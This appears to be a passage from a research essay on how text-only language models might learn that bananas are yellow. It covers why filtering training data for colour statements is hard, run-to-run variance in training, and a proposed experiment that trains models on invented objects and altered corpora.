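A sentence about a "banana-yellow" convertible is a hard case even for a human reader, because the colour name makes sense only because bananas are yellow, although the sentence isn't about fruit.

The best available counts for colour come from image captions. The filter that Norlund and colleagues used deleted 291,300 of 4,720,971 captions to cover 109 objects, or about 2,700 per object. It compared word stems, so it caught plurals, but it matched only eleven colour words and would have kept a caption that called a banana golden. It also deleted captions that named one of the objects and the colour of something else, such as "a banana in a blue bowl".

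Even a small share of missed statements can matter in a large corpus. Suppose a corpus the size of Olmo 3's stated a banana's colour once in every billion tokens, and a colour filter caught 17 of every 18 statements, as Misra and Mahowald's filter for rare phrases did. The filter would miss about 330 of the corpus's 5,900 statements. That could easily be enough for a model to learn the colour, since the larger OLMo model could name most stars' constellations when the star and constellation names appeared together in its training data only about 21 times on average.

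Searching by meaning could find more than searching by word, but it can also fail when the wording changes. *DataDignity* (2026) measures how often a trained scoring model ranks the source of an answer among its top ten documents. For the language model TinyLlama, the success rate was 78.2 percent with ordinary queries, 23.8 percent when synonyms replaced some of the words, and 18.6 percent when the query was indirect. For three other language models, the rate was 33 to 57 percent with synonyms and at most 22 percent with indirect queries.

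A training passage can contribute to a model's answer even if the two share almost no words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts on topics similar to those of passages in the training corpus, such as a story about a violinist to go with an article about a musician. The original passage ranked about 142nd on average out of some 320,000 by its contribution to predicting the new text, but about 20,917th by shared words. Influence scores, which measure that contribution, could therefore find some of the passages that a word filter misses. But the same relative position in a corpus of a billion documents would be about 440,000th, and people can't read that many documents to decide which ones state a colour.

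Translations make a fact harder to filter out of the training data. To remove Albert Einstein's field of work from Persian text, Oji and colleagues had to search for ten pairs of terms, combining two versions of his name with five of the word for physics. If a language has six common ways to refer to bananas and ten to describe yellow, the filter needs 60 pairs for that language alone. Leaving other languages unfiltered is riskiest for common subjects. In the model that had seen no Persian text about the subjects, facts hardly carried over from English if their subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English text. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model could answer in Persian 46 to 51 percent of the facts it knew in English. Bananas are probably among the common subjects. Knowledge may also pass more easily between English and Spanish than between English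 and Persian, which use different scripts.

Researchers could avoid most of these misses by deleting everything about bananas, but that would also delete the recipes, leaving the model with neither direct nor indirect evidence. Researchers could not then tell from the model's failure which kind of evidence it had needed.

### Visual knowledge at second hand

Even a perfect filter would not remove the influence of sight, because almost everyone who has described a banana has seen one. A text-only model therefore learns indirectly from what other people have seen. The clearest example is the BERT model that learned typical colours from image captions alone, since the caption writers had looked at the images.

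This affects what a text-only model's success can show about the gap view. If such a model knows the colour of bananas, it didn't need to process images itself, but we can't conclude that the knowledge would be in text if nobody had ever seen a banana. The choice between copying and inference isn't affected, because on both views the model's knowledge comes from text, whoever wrote it.

Text written by multimodal models could also hide gaps in what people write about how things look. For example, people seldom write down which part of a kettle is usually black. If a language model learned this from product descriptions written by a multimodal model, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it came from ordinary writing. Older corpora contain less text from multimodal models, but they are also smaller and have fewer of the rare statements that large models may rely on.

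### Differences between training runs

Even if researchers overcame all this and trained two models, one with the direct evidence and one without, random differences between training runs would blur the comparison. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* gives an idea of their size. The study tested small models on invented words they had never seen, using three random seeds. On six of the seven grammar tests, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 1 to 5 percentage points.

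A standard formula estimates how many training runs each version of the corpus needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the effect of the removed text, the number of runs that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level is about

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect of 3 points takes seven runs per version. One "yellow" sentence among 10,000 changes the loss by 0.000025. Even if the loss's standard deviation between runs were only 0.05, detecting that change would take about 63 million runs per version. Retraining can therefore test the effect of a kind of text, but not of a single sentence about a common fact.

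Averaging over repeated training runs can also hide a training example's effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should compare the full distribution of results across runs. In a simple demonstration, removing the example that most affected the distribution made the predictions much less certain but shifted their average only modestly. A different example had the largest effect on the average. Suppose every model trained on one corpus gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6 as the colour of bananas, while half the models trained on another give it 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The average is 0.6 for both, but half the models trained on the second corpus may well call bananas green.

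As Wang and colleagues point out, repeated training measures what the text contributes on average to models trained in this way. It also can't explain why one particular model outputs "yellow", which is what people usually ask.

### A proposed experiment

Invented objects avoid several of these problems because the corpus never mentions them and nobody has seen one. The experiment proposed here adapts this idea to colour.

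It builds on *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, which added sentences with invented words to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each invented word had between 0 and 100 supporting sentences. For about half of the seven grammatical patterns, the models learned from sentences with the same structure as the test sentence but different vocabulary. They rarely learned from sentences with a different structure.

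The invented words in that study were numbered tags that the software treated as single tokens. When the researchers tried natural-looking nonsense words, the models scored 81 to 91 percent on three tests without having met the words, compared with 47 to 62 percent for the tags. The researchers think the plural ending "s" revealed the answers. A model might likewise guess that a fruit called a "lemple" is yellow because the name resembles "lemon". The study's direct evidence consisted of the correct test sentences themselves, so a model trained on it only had to repeat them. A test of colour should use questions whose wording never appears in training.

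The proposed experiment has six steps:

1. Take an open corpus of about 100 billion tokens, mostly from before machine-written text became common. Create 480 tags for invented fruits, animals, tools and fabrics, and give each a random colour from the eleven basic ones. A model that knows only what kind of thing an object is will then be right about 9 percent of the time.
2. Divide the objects at random into five groups. They get only direct evidence, only indirect evidence, both in agreement, both in conflict, or neither. Vary the number of supporting sentences from 1 to 1,000, and add varied neutral sentences so that all the names are equally common.
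3. Write half of the indirect evidence so that word association suggests the wrong colour. For example, one text could say that pickers overlook a ripe fruit because it matches the leaves, and that cooks serve it with lemons. Association suggests yellow, but the fruit must be green.
4. For 100 real objects, including bananas, make four altered versions of the corpus. One lacks the direct evidence and another lacks an equal amount of random text about the same objects. In the third, the direct evidence gives a wrong colour, such as blue for bananas, and in the fourth, only the indirect evidence implies it.
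5. Make two more versions for the invented objects that have neither kind of evidence. One adds pictures with captions that never mention colour, and the other adds the same captions without the pictures.
6. Train a model with 1 billion parameters on the original corpus and each of the six altered versions, using at least five random seeds for each. Assign the invented objects to new groups and colours for each seed.

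That makes 35 training runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, together they would take less than a tenth of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, not counting the extra computation for the pictures.

Changing the indirect evidence would be the hardest part. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" in a direct statement is easy, but a recipe instruction to wait until the green has gone fits a blue banana as well as a yellow one. Someone would have to rewrite such passages to imply that the banana is blue, and readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment would have to check the rewritten passages.

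The three views predict different answers.

| Test | The model repeats text | The model infers appearance | Text leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object, direct evidence only | Stated colour | Stated colour | Stated colour, perhaps only after many repetitions |
| Invented object, indirect evidence only | Chance | Implied colour | Close to chance |
| Invented object, evidence in conflict | Stated colour | Moves towards the implied colour as indirect evidence increases | Stated colour |
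| Invented object, pictures but no evidence in text | No prediction | No prediction | Colour in the pictures |
| Banana, direct evidence removed | Chance | Yellow | Close to chance |
| Banana, direct evidence changed to blue | Blue | Yellow, or divided between the two | Blue |
| Banana, indirect evidence changed to blue | Yellow | Moves towards blue | Yellow |

All three views predict that removing random text about bananas will make little difference. The copying and gap views make the same predictions for almost every test without pictures, so distinguishing them requires comparing the version with pictures to the version with captions alone.

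Success on invented objects would show that a model can infer colours, but not that it learned the colour of bananas this way. The tests on real objects address that question, although their filters will miss some direct statements. The invented objects also show how many such statements a model needs, and so whether the missed ones matter. At one statement per billion tokens, the corpus would contain about 100 statements of a banana's colour, and a filter that caught 17 out of 18 would leave five or six. If models trained on five or six statements about an invented object did no better than chance, the missed statements probably couldn't explain why a model still answered "yellow".

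If a model with 1 billion parameters failed to learn from indirect evidence, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may be too small. In the repeat of the CoDa test, only versions of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters or more did better than simple word counts. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with a model at least that large before counting the failure as evidence against the inference view.
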